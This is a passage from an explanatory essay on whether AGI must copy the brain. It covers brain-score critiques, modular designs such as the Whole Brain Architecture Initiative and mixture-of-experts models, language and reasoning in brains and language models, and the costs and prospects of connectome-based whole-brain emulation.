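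In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track their own position, varying the design. Nearly 90% learned to do it, but only about 10% of those developed anything like grid cells. Whether they did depended mainly on how the researchers represented the correct position during training. Grid-like cells usually appeared only when the researchers used artificial place cells with a ring of inhibition around each cell's preferred location, a feature that real place cells aren't known to have.

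Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier networks, replied that their theory already explained which designs produce grid cells, and that the survey included many designs the theory predicted would fail. That's a fair defence of the theory, but it implies that learning to navigate isn't enough to produce grid cells. Finding them in one network is therefore weak evidence about why the brain has them, and weaker still if the researchers tried several designs and reported only the one that worked.

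### Bowers's critique

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly in 2022 that most brain scores come from sets of ordinary images in which many features vary together, so a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. In photographs, for example, things shaped like elephants nearly always have elephant skin. The responses of a network that relies on texture will therefore correlate with those of a brain that relies on shape. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by changing one feature while keeping the other fixed.

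In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard convolutional networks tended to classify it by its texture, as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues reviewed many other psychological experiments and said that networks failed to reproduce most of the results. In one experiment, people found it harder to see a small offset between two lines when a square surrounded the lines. Adding more squares in a row made the offset easier to see again, but standard networks don't show this effect.

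The journal published the paper with replies from other researchers. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for writing hypotheses, so when one network fails, it rules out only the hypothesis that network expresses. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues argued that progress requires both models that can take any image as input and a common set of tests, which should include the psychological experiments.

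Both sides therefore want controlled experiments, and they differ mainly on whether current networks are a promising start. Networks have since come closer to people on some of the tests they failed. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

Bowers's logical point doesn't depend on any particular failure, though, because many different networks can fit the same recordings. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* therefore uses prediction accuracy only to check that its networks are valid, and relies on other analyses to work out what each brain area responds to.

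### What would be stronger evidence

A high score means that one layer of the network contains much of the information behind a brain region's reliable responses to the kinds of items tested, and that a weighted sum can extract it. But the network may arrive at that information through different steps than the brain does, and the region may also do things the test doesn't measure.

Stronger evidence comes from using a network to control brain activity. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design unnatural patterns that should make chosen V4 sites fire as strongly as possible. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* reports that the patterns raised firing rates 39% above the highest rate for natural images. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT2-xl to choose sentences that could nearly double the response of new participants' language areas, or almost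 eliminate it, relative to ordinary sentences. A model that had only learned coincidences in ordinary images or text would be unlikely to do this.

Researchers can also alter something inside a network and observe what else changes. In 2026, the computer scientist Mariya Toneva proposed treating models this way, as organisms to experiment on. For *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained some language models to lose their match with brain recordings while keeping their general ability to model text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic skill than comparison models that kept the match. Training models to match the brain better often improved their linguistic skill.

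This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the match deliberately. But the training may have removed knowledge of language that the brain recordings also reflect. In that case, models and brains share some useful information about language but may process it differently.

Shared errors are also informative if they occur more often than chance would produce. Suppose a person and a network each classify 80% of images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

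In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that people made errors consistent with one another's, but that convolutional networks' errors were consistent with people's at a rate barely above chance. The following year, networks trained on much larger image collections came closer to matching people's errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared monkeys, people and networks in *A battery of image classification challenges* and found both shared and distinct behaviour.

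A network could pass all of these tests and still learn differently from the brain. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked in the human brain for signs of the error signals that backpropagation sends through a network. Neither the order nor the location of the signals fitted a biologically plausible version of backpropagation. The researchers conclude that deep networks and brains may represent similar things, but probably learn to do so by different mechanisms.

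## Does general intelligence need many specialised networks working together?

A generally intelligent network may not have to learn or represent things as the brain does, but it could still need the brain's division of labour. The argument from regions is based on the assumption that it does, with a separate network for each function. This assumption combines three claims, from weakest to strongest: that specialised parts are useful, that engineers must design the parts separately and then join them, and that the parts must follow the brain's plan. People often offer evidence for the first claim as if it supported the other two.

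### Building by the brain's plan

Since 2015, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit, has promoted building AGI by copying the brain's layout. Its central hypothesis is that the brain's abilities come from learning machines working together, each with a well-defined function. If engineers build an artificial version of each machine and connect them as the brain does, the result should have abilities like a person's, or better. Hiroshi Yamakawa, the initiative's leader, says in Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017) that artificial networks already contain some of the brain's functional parts, so engineers can use them to draw up a roadmap to AGI.

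Yamakawa (2021) argues in *The whole brain architecture approach* that engineers could combine learning methods in far too many ways to try them all, and that the brain is an arrangement that works. He doesn't claim that copying it is the only way to build AGI. Suppose a system has ten parts and each could use any of five learning methods. That makes about 10 million combinations. The parts also have 90 possible one-way connections between them, each present or absent, which multiplies the total by about 10^27. If anatomy settles the connections, only the 10 million combinations remain.

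Yamakawa thinks that a list of large regions, such as the hippocampus and the basal ganglia, is too coarse to reproduce what the brain does. So even a supporter of the general idea would find little use for a map with eight or nine rows. Modelling the chemistry inside each neuron would be too demanding, so he chooses a level in between, where the smallest unit is the "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of roughly one type in one region.

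The initiative describes each part of the brain with two diagrams. The brain information flow shows the anatomy, with circuits as points and bundles of axons as arrows between them. The hypothetical component diagram shows a possible piece of software, including what each component calculates and what it sends to the others. A programmer who knows little neuroscience can use the second diagram as a specification.

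For most circuits, nobody knows what the component diagram should contain. Yamakawa's way of filling it in, called Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition, has three steps:

1. Choose a region, record its anatomy and decide what the region as a whole does. Check that some set of components could turn its inputs into its outputs.
2. Divide that overall function into smaller ones, in as many ways as the wiring allows.
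3. Reject any division that conflicts with evidence from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

The result depends on getting the first step right, but neuroscientists rarely know everything a region does. Several divisions may also remain after the third step. Yamakawa accepts this, and his database can hold contradictory diagrams. He calls them hypothetical because they may not describe the real brain.

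### From a circuit to a program

Yamakawa's main example is the basal ganglia. He uses a standard method called actor-critic learning to divide their role in reward learning between a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses what to do.

The circuits on the anatomical diagram include the matrix (a compartment of the striatum) and the part of the midbrain that sends dopamine to the striatum. On the component diagram, the matrix becomes a component that calculates the value of each possible action, and the midbrain circuit becomes one that calculates the temporal-difference (TD) error. The arrow labelled "dopamine" on the first diagram is labelled "TD error" on the second.

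Programmers first write each component as a simple fixed rule, to check that the whole system runs. They then replace the rules one at a time with components that learn. For example, a robot chooses between two levers, and the critic's rule always predicts a reward of 0.4. The robot pulls the left lever and gets a reward of 1, which ends the trial, so the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the actor adjusts its value for the chosen lever by half of each error, its value for the left lever should rise by 0.3. Once that works, the programmers can swap in a critic that also learns by half of each error, and its prediction should rise from 0.4 to 0.7.

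Yamakawa would then compare the program's structure, performance and timing of activity with the brain's. He also suggests damaging part of the program to see whether it fails as people with a similar brain injury do. In the example, removing the error component should stop the robot from learning anything new without changing its existing preferences.

A collection of separate programs, one for each task, still wouldn't be an AGI, because it couldn't use what it learned in one task to do another. Yamakawa therefore plans to merge the programs. If two of them contain a component for the same brain circuit, engineers would keep the better version or design one that does both jobs. One reason to copy the brain's plan is to find out which components should be shared.

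### What the initiative has built

Yamakawa's roadmap has four milestones: an anatomical diagram of almost the whole brain, component diagrams that cover it, a single program that combines them, and finally a search for AGI among versions of that program. He adds that something may still be missing even when all the parts seem to work together.

By 2021, the researchers had a prototype database and a few component diagrams. The first diagram showed where the entorhinal cortex tracks an animal's position from its movements. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language*, published the next year, applied the approach to finding sounds and words in continuous speech.

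*A whole brain probabilistic generative model* (Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2022) describes several robots based on related ideas. One prototype combined three kinds of learning, following Doya's proposal about the cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum. Robots learned the names of objects and places by interacting with people, and one learned from its own experience how to use objects. But Taniguchi and colleagues say nobody has yet simulated the full complexity of the brain's functions. Earlier attempts to model the whole brain, such as Spaun, handled only limited tasks, including recognising images and controlling a simulated arm.

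The initiative opened BRAES (2023), a website for reviewing and sharing its diagrams, in February 2023. A year later, the anatomical diagram was still incomplete. Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) wrote in *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* that covering the whole brain would require software that automatically extracts anatomy from research papers. More than 100 people attended the first international workshop in July 2024, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). The initiative revised its manual for contributors in September 2025.

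The project is small, so its slow progress is only weak evidence against its hypothesis. But over the same period, developers who mostly ignored how the brain is organised built far more capable systems. Unless those systems stall before reaching AGI, it will be hard to argue that AGI must be organised like the brain.

### Language and reasoning in the brain

The best argument from neuroscience for separate networks is that language and reasoning seem to use different parts of the brain, even though people often think in words.

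Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT tested this with brain scans. They first find each person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. They then measure the same areas during other tasks. Finding the areas separately in each person avoids the blurring that averaging across people can cause.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews results showing that the brain's language areas respond when people hear, read or produce sentences. These areas don't respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or think about what someone else believes. Logic, arithmetic and code engage the multiple demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, even if the problem is written in words.

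Brain damage provides a stronger test. People with global aphasia lose nearly all their ability to produce and understand language, but some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who often couldn't tell from a sentence who had done what to whom, but could still solve subtraction problems in which the order of the numbers mattered.

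The more of the multiple demand network a person loses to brain damage, the worse they tend to do on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In 2018, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that damage to the language areas didn't predict this decline. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites a study by Hope Kean and colleagues of people with aphasia. That study suggests that formal logical reasoning doesn't depend on natural language either.

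*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) cites a study that seems to conflict with this, reporting impaired reasoning and problem-solving in people with aphasia. But a stroke often damages more than the language areas, so a patient can lose both language and reasoning even if the two are separate. People who lose nearly all their language and still reason well are more informative. They learned to reason before losing their language, though, so they can't show that a person, or a machine, could learn to reason without it.

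The same research also suggests that the brain's division of labour has limits. The multiple demand network is named for its part in many kinds of difficult task, including logic, mathematics, computer code and problems about physical objects, so the brain apparently doesn't need a separate network for each. Further research could change this conclusion, since a 2025 preprint by Kean and colleagues, listed in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), reports a network specialised for abstract formal reasoning.

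### What this predicted for language models

Mahowald and colleagues use the brain evidence to divide language ability into two parts. Formal competence is knowing a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" instead of "is asleep". Functional competence is the ability to use language in real situations, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of events and understanding other people.

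In the April 2024 version of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues argued that learning to predict the next word is enough for formal competence, but not necessarily for functional competence. They noted that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and that GPT-4 failed at arithmetic with larger numbers. Language models also stated false facts and might contradict themselves, for example by saying that Arthur doesn't own a dog and then describing the dog as brown. Developers were already connecting models to calculators and other programs, which Mahowald and colleagues saw as consistent with the brain's use of separate mechanisms.

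Nancy Kanwisher, one of their co-authors, made a stronger claim about language models to Scientific American. She said "we shouldn't expect them to be able to think" because "they're language processors."

The brain evidence shows that language ability doesn't guarantee reasoning ability, but it doesn't show that a single network can't acquire both. Text contains many proofs, arguments and plans, and a network trained to predict the next line of a proof might learn some reasoning along with the language. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They say the limit on functional competence depends on how much information text contains and how well a model can use it.

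### What happened with reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering and learn partly from rewards for correct answers, became common in 2025.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published an unusually clear test in January 2025. Its researchers started with a model that had learned to predict text, then trained it mainly with rewards for correct answers. Its score on a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The training only adjusted the weights of the existing network, without adding a reasoning module. Reasoning models in 2026 solve much harder problems.

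The result suggests that Mahowald and colleagues were right to expect ordinary text prediction to fall short. But predicting text may have taught the model more than its first answers showed. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared several models before and after this kind of training. Given many attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. In those cases, the rewards had mostly made the models more reliable at using abilities they already had.

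Reasoning models didn't need a separate network for reasoning. They reason in words, although people's language areas are fairly inactive during logic and mathematics. Despite this difference, similar problems are hard for both. In 2025, Andrea de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues found that people took longer on the problems for which a reasoning model wrote more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* reports a similar match when the task is to find the best explanation for some evidence. These matches don't show that models and brains divide the work in the same way.

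Other parts of the 2024 criticism have held up better. For example, current models still sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and scoring higher in mathematics doesn't necessarily fix that.

### Specialised groups inside one network

Training can also create specialised parts in a network that nobody divided into modules. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 simple tasks that neuroscientists use to study memory and decision-making. After training, the units had formed clusters that were active in different groups of tasks. When the researchers disabled a cluster, the network got worse mainly at the tasks that used it.

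The network could also combine what it had learned. Suppose "Go" means looking towards a light, "Anti" means looking away from it, and "Delay Go" means waiting before looking towards it. The researchers could get the network to wait and then look away by combining the instructions for the other tasks:

Delay Anti = Anti + (Delay Go − Go)

Subtracting "Go" from "Delay Go" leaves something close to an instruction to wait. But clear clusters didn't always form. When the network learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protected earlier learning, more of its units took part in a mix of tasks.

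Katharina Dobs and colleagues reported a similar result for vision in 2022. Networks trained only on objects did poorly at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces did poorly with objects. When the researchers trained one network on both, it developed partly separate systems without any instruction to do so. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces hurt face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. The degree of separation varied for other categories of images.

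Language models contain specialised units too. In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues searched 18 models for language units, using the method that Fedorenko's group uses with people. They selected the units that responded much more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Disabling a small fraction of these units severely damaged the models' language, while disabling the same number of random units did little harm. The researchers also looked for units specialised for reasoning and for understanding other people, and found them in some models but not in others.

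Damaging a text-only model's language ability only partly resembles aphasia. A person who can't understand sentences can still solve a problem written as numbers or shown on a chessboard, but the model receives everything as text, so the damage may make it impossible to tell whether it could still reason.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, linked groups of units to whole brain networks. They ran four models on the transcript of a spoken story, reduced the activity of all the units in each model to 64 patterns, and used those patterns to predict brain scans of 59 people who had listened to the story. One pattern in Llama 3, for example, went with higher activity in the language network and two networks involved in noticing important events, and with lower activity in part of the visual cortex.

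That pattern involves several brain networks at once, so it isn't an artificial copy of any one of them. The method assigns each unit to the pattern that contributes most to its activity, which produces groups whether or not the model has natural divisions. These links are correlations, so they're weaker evidence of specialised parts than the results of the experiments that disabled units. Researchers are still studying the idea, as the title of *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) indicates.

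### Why "experts" aren't like brain regions

Many large language models use a design called a mixture of experts. In most of them, the experts are small parts of the model, which selects among them repeatedly while it processes a single sentence. This differs from Scientific American's description of the experts as separate networks that pool their answers to a query.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has a block of units that processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces that block with several alternatives, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. If it chooses two, the result is

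output = g₁·E₁(x) + g₂·E₂(x)

In this equation, x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the two experts' outputs, and g₁ and g₂ are weights that add up to 1. Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The layer uses only the two with the highest scores, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The next layer has its own router and experts.

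The main purpose of this design is to save computation. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has about 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion for each token. Its developers checked whether different experts handled different subjects, such as biology and philosophy, and found no obvious pattern. The router's choices seemed to depend more on grammar and layout, and it often sent the indentation in code to the same experts. Experts in OLMoE, a model from 2024, specialised more by subject, so how much experts specialise depends on the model's design and training.

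Developers also usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly among the experts, because an unused expert wastes memory. The fusiform face area, by contrast, responds most strongly to faces. A module usually means a part that has its own task and exchanges limited information with other parts, but an expert often has no identifiable task. The DeepSeek model that improved at mathematics was a mixture of experts, but nobody had assigned any of its experts to reasoning.

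Training a router is difficult because it has to learn which expert suits each token while the experts are still changing. Edoardo Ponti, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told Scientific American that this is a "chicken-and-egg problem". Splitting a system into parts therefore adds the task of choosing which part to use.

### How the parts could share information

Specialised parts also have to exchange information. Anna Ivanova, who led the language and thought paper with Mahowald, told the magazine that nobody yet knows how information gets from the brain's language system to its systems for logical or social reasoning.

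One possible answer is global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain's modules work mostly on their own but compete, about ten times a second, to put information into a shared store. The store is small, so only the winning module's information gets in, and every other module can then use it. Engineers can use this design without deciding whether it would make a machine conscious.

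The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks the lack of room is an advantage, because it forces a system to find simple rules instead of keeping every detail. A vision module and a language module also represent things differently, so something has to translate between them. Ryota Kanai and Rufin VanRullen proposed doing this by matching the patterns of relationships within each module. "Dog" is related to "cat" in text much as pictures of dogs are related to pictures of cats, so the two modules can be lined up without a list of which words go with which pictures.

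Engineers might not have to design the workspace. Kanai and colleagues studied Perceiver, a DeepMind model from 2021 that combines text, images and sound. They found the main features of a workspace in it, including independent modules and a working memory, although its developers hadn't set out to build one. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a shared workspace inside a trained network. If training can produce both specialised parts and a way for them to share information, there is less reason to design each part separately.

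### Imposed modules compared with a single model

Some researchers design a network around the brain's divisions from the start. In *Brain-inspired AI Agent*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose a system in which each module represents an area of the cortex. For example, an image-recognition network would stand in for the primary visual cortex, and a language model for part of the prefrontal cortex. But the modules don't match areas one to one, because the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex appears under decision-making, reasoning and optimisation. Someone following the plan has to decide whether to build one module or three for it.

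In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this idea directly with a design called Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners. They divided the layers of an existing language model into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, each corresponding to a known brain network. They first trained the experts on examples sorted by type, then trained the whole model together. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced the model's scores in mathematics. The divided model did as well as or better than similar models without specialised experts on several tests of reasoning.

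That is good evidence that divisions taken from the brain can help a network. It doesn't show that a network needs them, because the researchers started with a model that had already learned a great deal without them. They also used models much smaller than the leading ones, so the advantage might disappear at a larger scale.

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop convolutional networks, proposed a more ambitious design in 2022. One module perceives the world, and a second predicts what will happen next. Others estimate how bad each outcome would be, choose actions and hold short-term memories, and a "configurator" adjusts the rest for each task. To pick up a cup, the system would predict the results of several movements and choose the best. LeCun compares some of the modules to brain regions, but he suggests a single adjustable model of the world instead of a separate one for each situation.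 His design therefore has fewer specialised parts than a map matching brain regions to AI systems would suggest.

Researchers have built part of this design. In 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict events from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm. This shows that the prediction module can be useful, but it is far from a test of the complete design.

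Other designs separate language from reasoning without copying particular brain regions. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), a language model translates sentences into a formal description of their meaning, and a separate process reasons about that description. Google DeepMind used a similar division at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into a formal language, and two specialised systems solved four of the six, earning a silver-medal score. Some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of the company's general language model, Gemini, read six new problems in ordinary language, wrote its proofs the same way, and solved five within the normal time limit of four and a half hours.

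This comparison shows that an advantage from separate modules can be temporary. A specialised system may reach a level of performance before a general model learns to match it. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because the problems were different and AI methods had improved in many ways over the year.

Developers often combine the two approaches by giving a single general model access to search engines, calculators, programs that run code, and files where it can save notes. These tools are useful specialised parts. A calculator multiplies large numbers exactly, whereas GPT-4 often made mistakes. However, many of the tools aren't neural networks, and their designers didn't model them on brain regions. They usually exchange information with the model as text.

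Designing a separate system for an ability makes most sense when an exact method already exists, as it does for multiplication, or when training a single model hasn't produced the ability. Long-term memory may be an example of the second case, since saved notes don't let a model improve with practice as a person does. Engineers may have to build a separate memory system, although it wouldn't necessarily have to work like a hippocampus.

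## Does AGI depend on a wiring map or a working copy of the brain?

Engineers could try to copy a whole brain instead of designing its parts one by one. This approach, called whole-brain emulation, requires a connectome, which is a map of which neurons connect to which, and the rules that the connected cells follow. Nobody has done this convincingly for any animal, but that doesn't by itself show that AGI is far away.

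### How researchers make a connectome

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method for mapping a brain's wiring, which destroys the brain. Researchers use chemicals to preserve the dead brain's structure, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They image every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

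The images show where neurons connect, but very little of their chemistry. They don't show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels a cell uses, so they give only a rough idea of how strong each connection is. They also capture a single moment, so they can't show how synapses change as the animal learns. And some signals don't travel through synapses, such as those carried by neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release and that can affect cells some distance away.

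A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until synapses are visible under a light microscope. It preserves labels attached to particular proteins, so it could provide some of the missing chemical information.

### From a worm to a human brain

The table compares three connectomes with a human brain. The fly's data size is the approximate size of the actual images. The other data sizes assume one measurement every 10 nanometres in each direction, at two bytes each, so a cubic millimetre contains 100,000³ = 10^15 measurements, or 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes).

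| Map | Neurons | Image data | Neurons in a human brain, as a multiple | Data for a human brain, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), 1986 | About 300 | 4–12 terabytes | 290 million | About 300 million |
| Adult fruit fly, 2024 | About 140,000 | About 100 terabytes | 610,000 | About 24 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | About 120,000 | About 2 petabytes | 720,000 | About 1.2 million |
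| Whole human brain (no map exists) | 86 billion | 2–2.8 billion terabytes | 1 | 1 |

The piece of mouse cortex has fewer neurons than the fly's brain but about ten times as many synapses, some 523 million. It makes up 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and researchers have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons they identified in it.

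Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace.

### Predicting activity from wiring

Wiring can predict a lot when researchers also know what a circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the cells that a fruit fly uses to detect motion. They combined maps of small patches and repeated the pattern across the fly's field of view. This gave them a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The strength of each connection follows a simple rule:

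weight = sign × strength per synapse × number of synapses

The connectome gives the number of synapses in each connection, and data on chemical messengers and receptors show whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Training sets a resting voltage and a response speed for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected cell types. All connections between the same two cell types share that strength per synapse, so a connection with ten synapses is twice as strong as one with five. The model has 734 adjustable numbers in all, compared with more than a million for a model without the wiring data.

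The researchers trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using recordings of brain activity, and compared its predictions with 26 earlier studies. Some cells respond more when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Taken together, the ten best versions of the network correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types where it was known. They also predicted that two families of cells, T4 and T5, detect the direction of motion.

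The model needed both the wiring and the training. With the real wiring and random values for the adjustable numbers, it still got the brightness preferences right but did poorly on direction. A trained network built only from information about which cell types connect to each other also predicted poorly.

Wiring and training together didn't fully determine how the model's cells behaved. In some of the 50 trained versions, a cell type called T4c responded most strongly to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded most strongly to downward motion or showed no preference, although all three groups did almost equally well at the task. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave, and it performs only one of the visual system's many jobs.

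### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm is the clearest example of an animal whose complete wiring map hasn't led to a working copy. Researchers spent 15 years on the 1986 map, tracing neurons on printed images with coloured pens. Later teams produced about ten more maps from individual worms. But nobody has built a model that does everything a worm does, including learning to avoid a chemical it associates with harm.

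OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. Researchers have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to estimate others from related channels in other animals. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the body but receive no feedback from it. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm responds to its surroundings and crawls in realistic zigzags, but its connections are fixed, so it can't learn.

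In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They activated individual neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and around 150 receptors for them.

The same uncertainty applies to the fly's brain. Some analyses of its connectome find short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds instead that small groups of neurons act largely independently, and says that experiments are needed to determine how far signals travel.

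The fly's motion circuit was probably easier to model than the worm's whole nervous system, because its function is well understood and it repeats the same pattern hundreds of times. The worm's 300 or so neurons belong to more than 100 classes, so researchers can learn little about most of them by measuring one.

### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of the fly's brain to a virtual body. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation research, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm a couple of days after the video that the company had "uploaded" a fly.

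Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a combination of published parts: a simple model of about 140,000 neurons based on the fly's connectome, Lappalainen's model of the visual system, and a virtual body with 87 joints. The brain model and virtual body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to move each of the simulated fly's legs. The simulated brain influences them through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain, and the team chose by hand how much each one affects movement. The visual model had little effect on what the fly did. The simulation largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

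*The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington, soon showed why realistic walking is weak evidence of a realistic brain. The group connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. All the learning happened in the artificial network, so a randomly connected "brain" might have worked just as well. Peer reviewers criticised the group for not testing this. They also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm.

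The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says that Eon used reinforcement learning, while Eon calls its method imitation learning. Both could be true, since reinforcement learning can reward a controller for matching recorded movements. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Shiu is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and their report gives criteria for judging such claims. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. In the report, seven properties determine where a model falls between pure simulation and full emulation:

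- the accuracy of their connections
- the share of neurons they include
- the variety of cell types
- how their connections change
- the detail of each neuron
- chemical modulation
- timing

A "whole brain" model must include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. Eon's fly model captures the number of neurons and their connections well, but captures learning and chemical modulation poorly.

### Bottlenecks, costs and dates

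Zanichelli and colleagues also rated existing models on ten measures and found that none scored highly on all of them. One reason is that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving individual spikes. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, but the methods used are usually too slow to show single spikes. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or little more than 1% of the brain.

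Recording a whole mammalian brain may remain impractical because the animal has to stay alive during recording, whereas researchers can take years to image dead tissue. The report therefore recommends using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour. Researchers could then apply what they learn to larger brains that they can map but can't fully record.

For models of mammalian brains, the main hardware limits are memory and the speed of connections between chips. The report estimates that a simplified model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one modern chip can supply. The model would also need 1–2 terabytes of memory, or four to seven of the report's comparison chips, which have 0.288 terabytes each.

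According to a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, scientists expect full emulations of the fly and zebrafish brains in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. Max Schons, who led the project, gave rough estimates of cost and timing in an article released with the report. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He added that the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his range to the end of the century.

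### Could emulation arrive in time to affect AI?

Some supporters of brain emulation hope it will make advanced AI safer. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the idea that AI with a brain-like design might be easier to align with human values. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's stated aim: "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence." Another proposal is to copy trusted people and have the copies help oversee AI. Better AI could also speed up emulation research, as it already has for tracing neurons.

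Sceptics reply that the slowest steps are physical. Preparing and imaging a human brain would take months even with thousands of microscopes. The process destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record an essential molecule couldn't go back for it, and would want to test the whole procedure on mice first. The rules of learning are even harder to measure, because nobody can image a synapse in that much detail and then watch it change over the following days. On this view, emulation would probably take at least another year even if AGI already existed and did all the analysis.

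Early emulations would also be expensive to run. If each human neuron needs the 15–30 kilobytes of memory that the report estimates for a mouse neuron, a human brain would need 1.3–2.6 petabytes, which would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of the same chips. At $3 per chip per hour, emulating an hour of one person's thinking at normal speed would cost $13,000 to $27,000. Better methods could reduce that cost, but it would have to fall enormously to compete with the cost of hiring the person.

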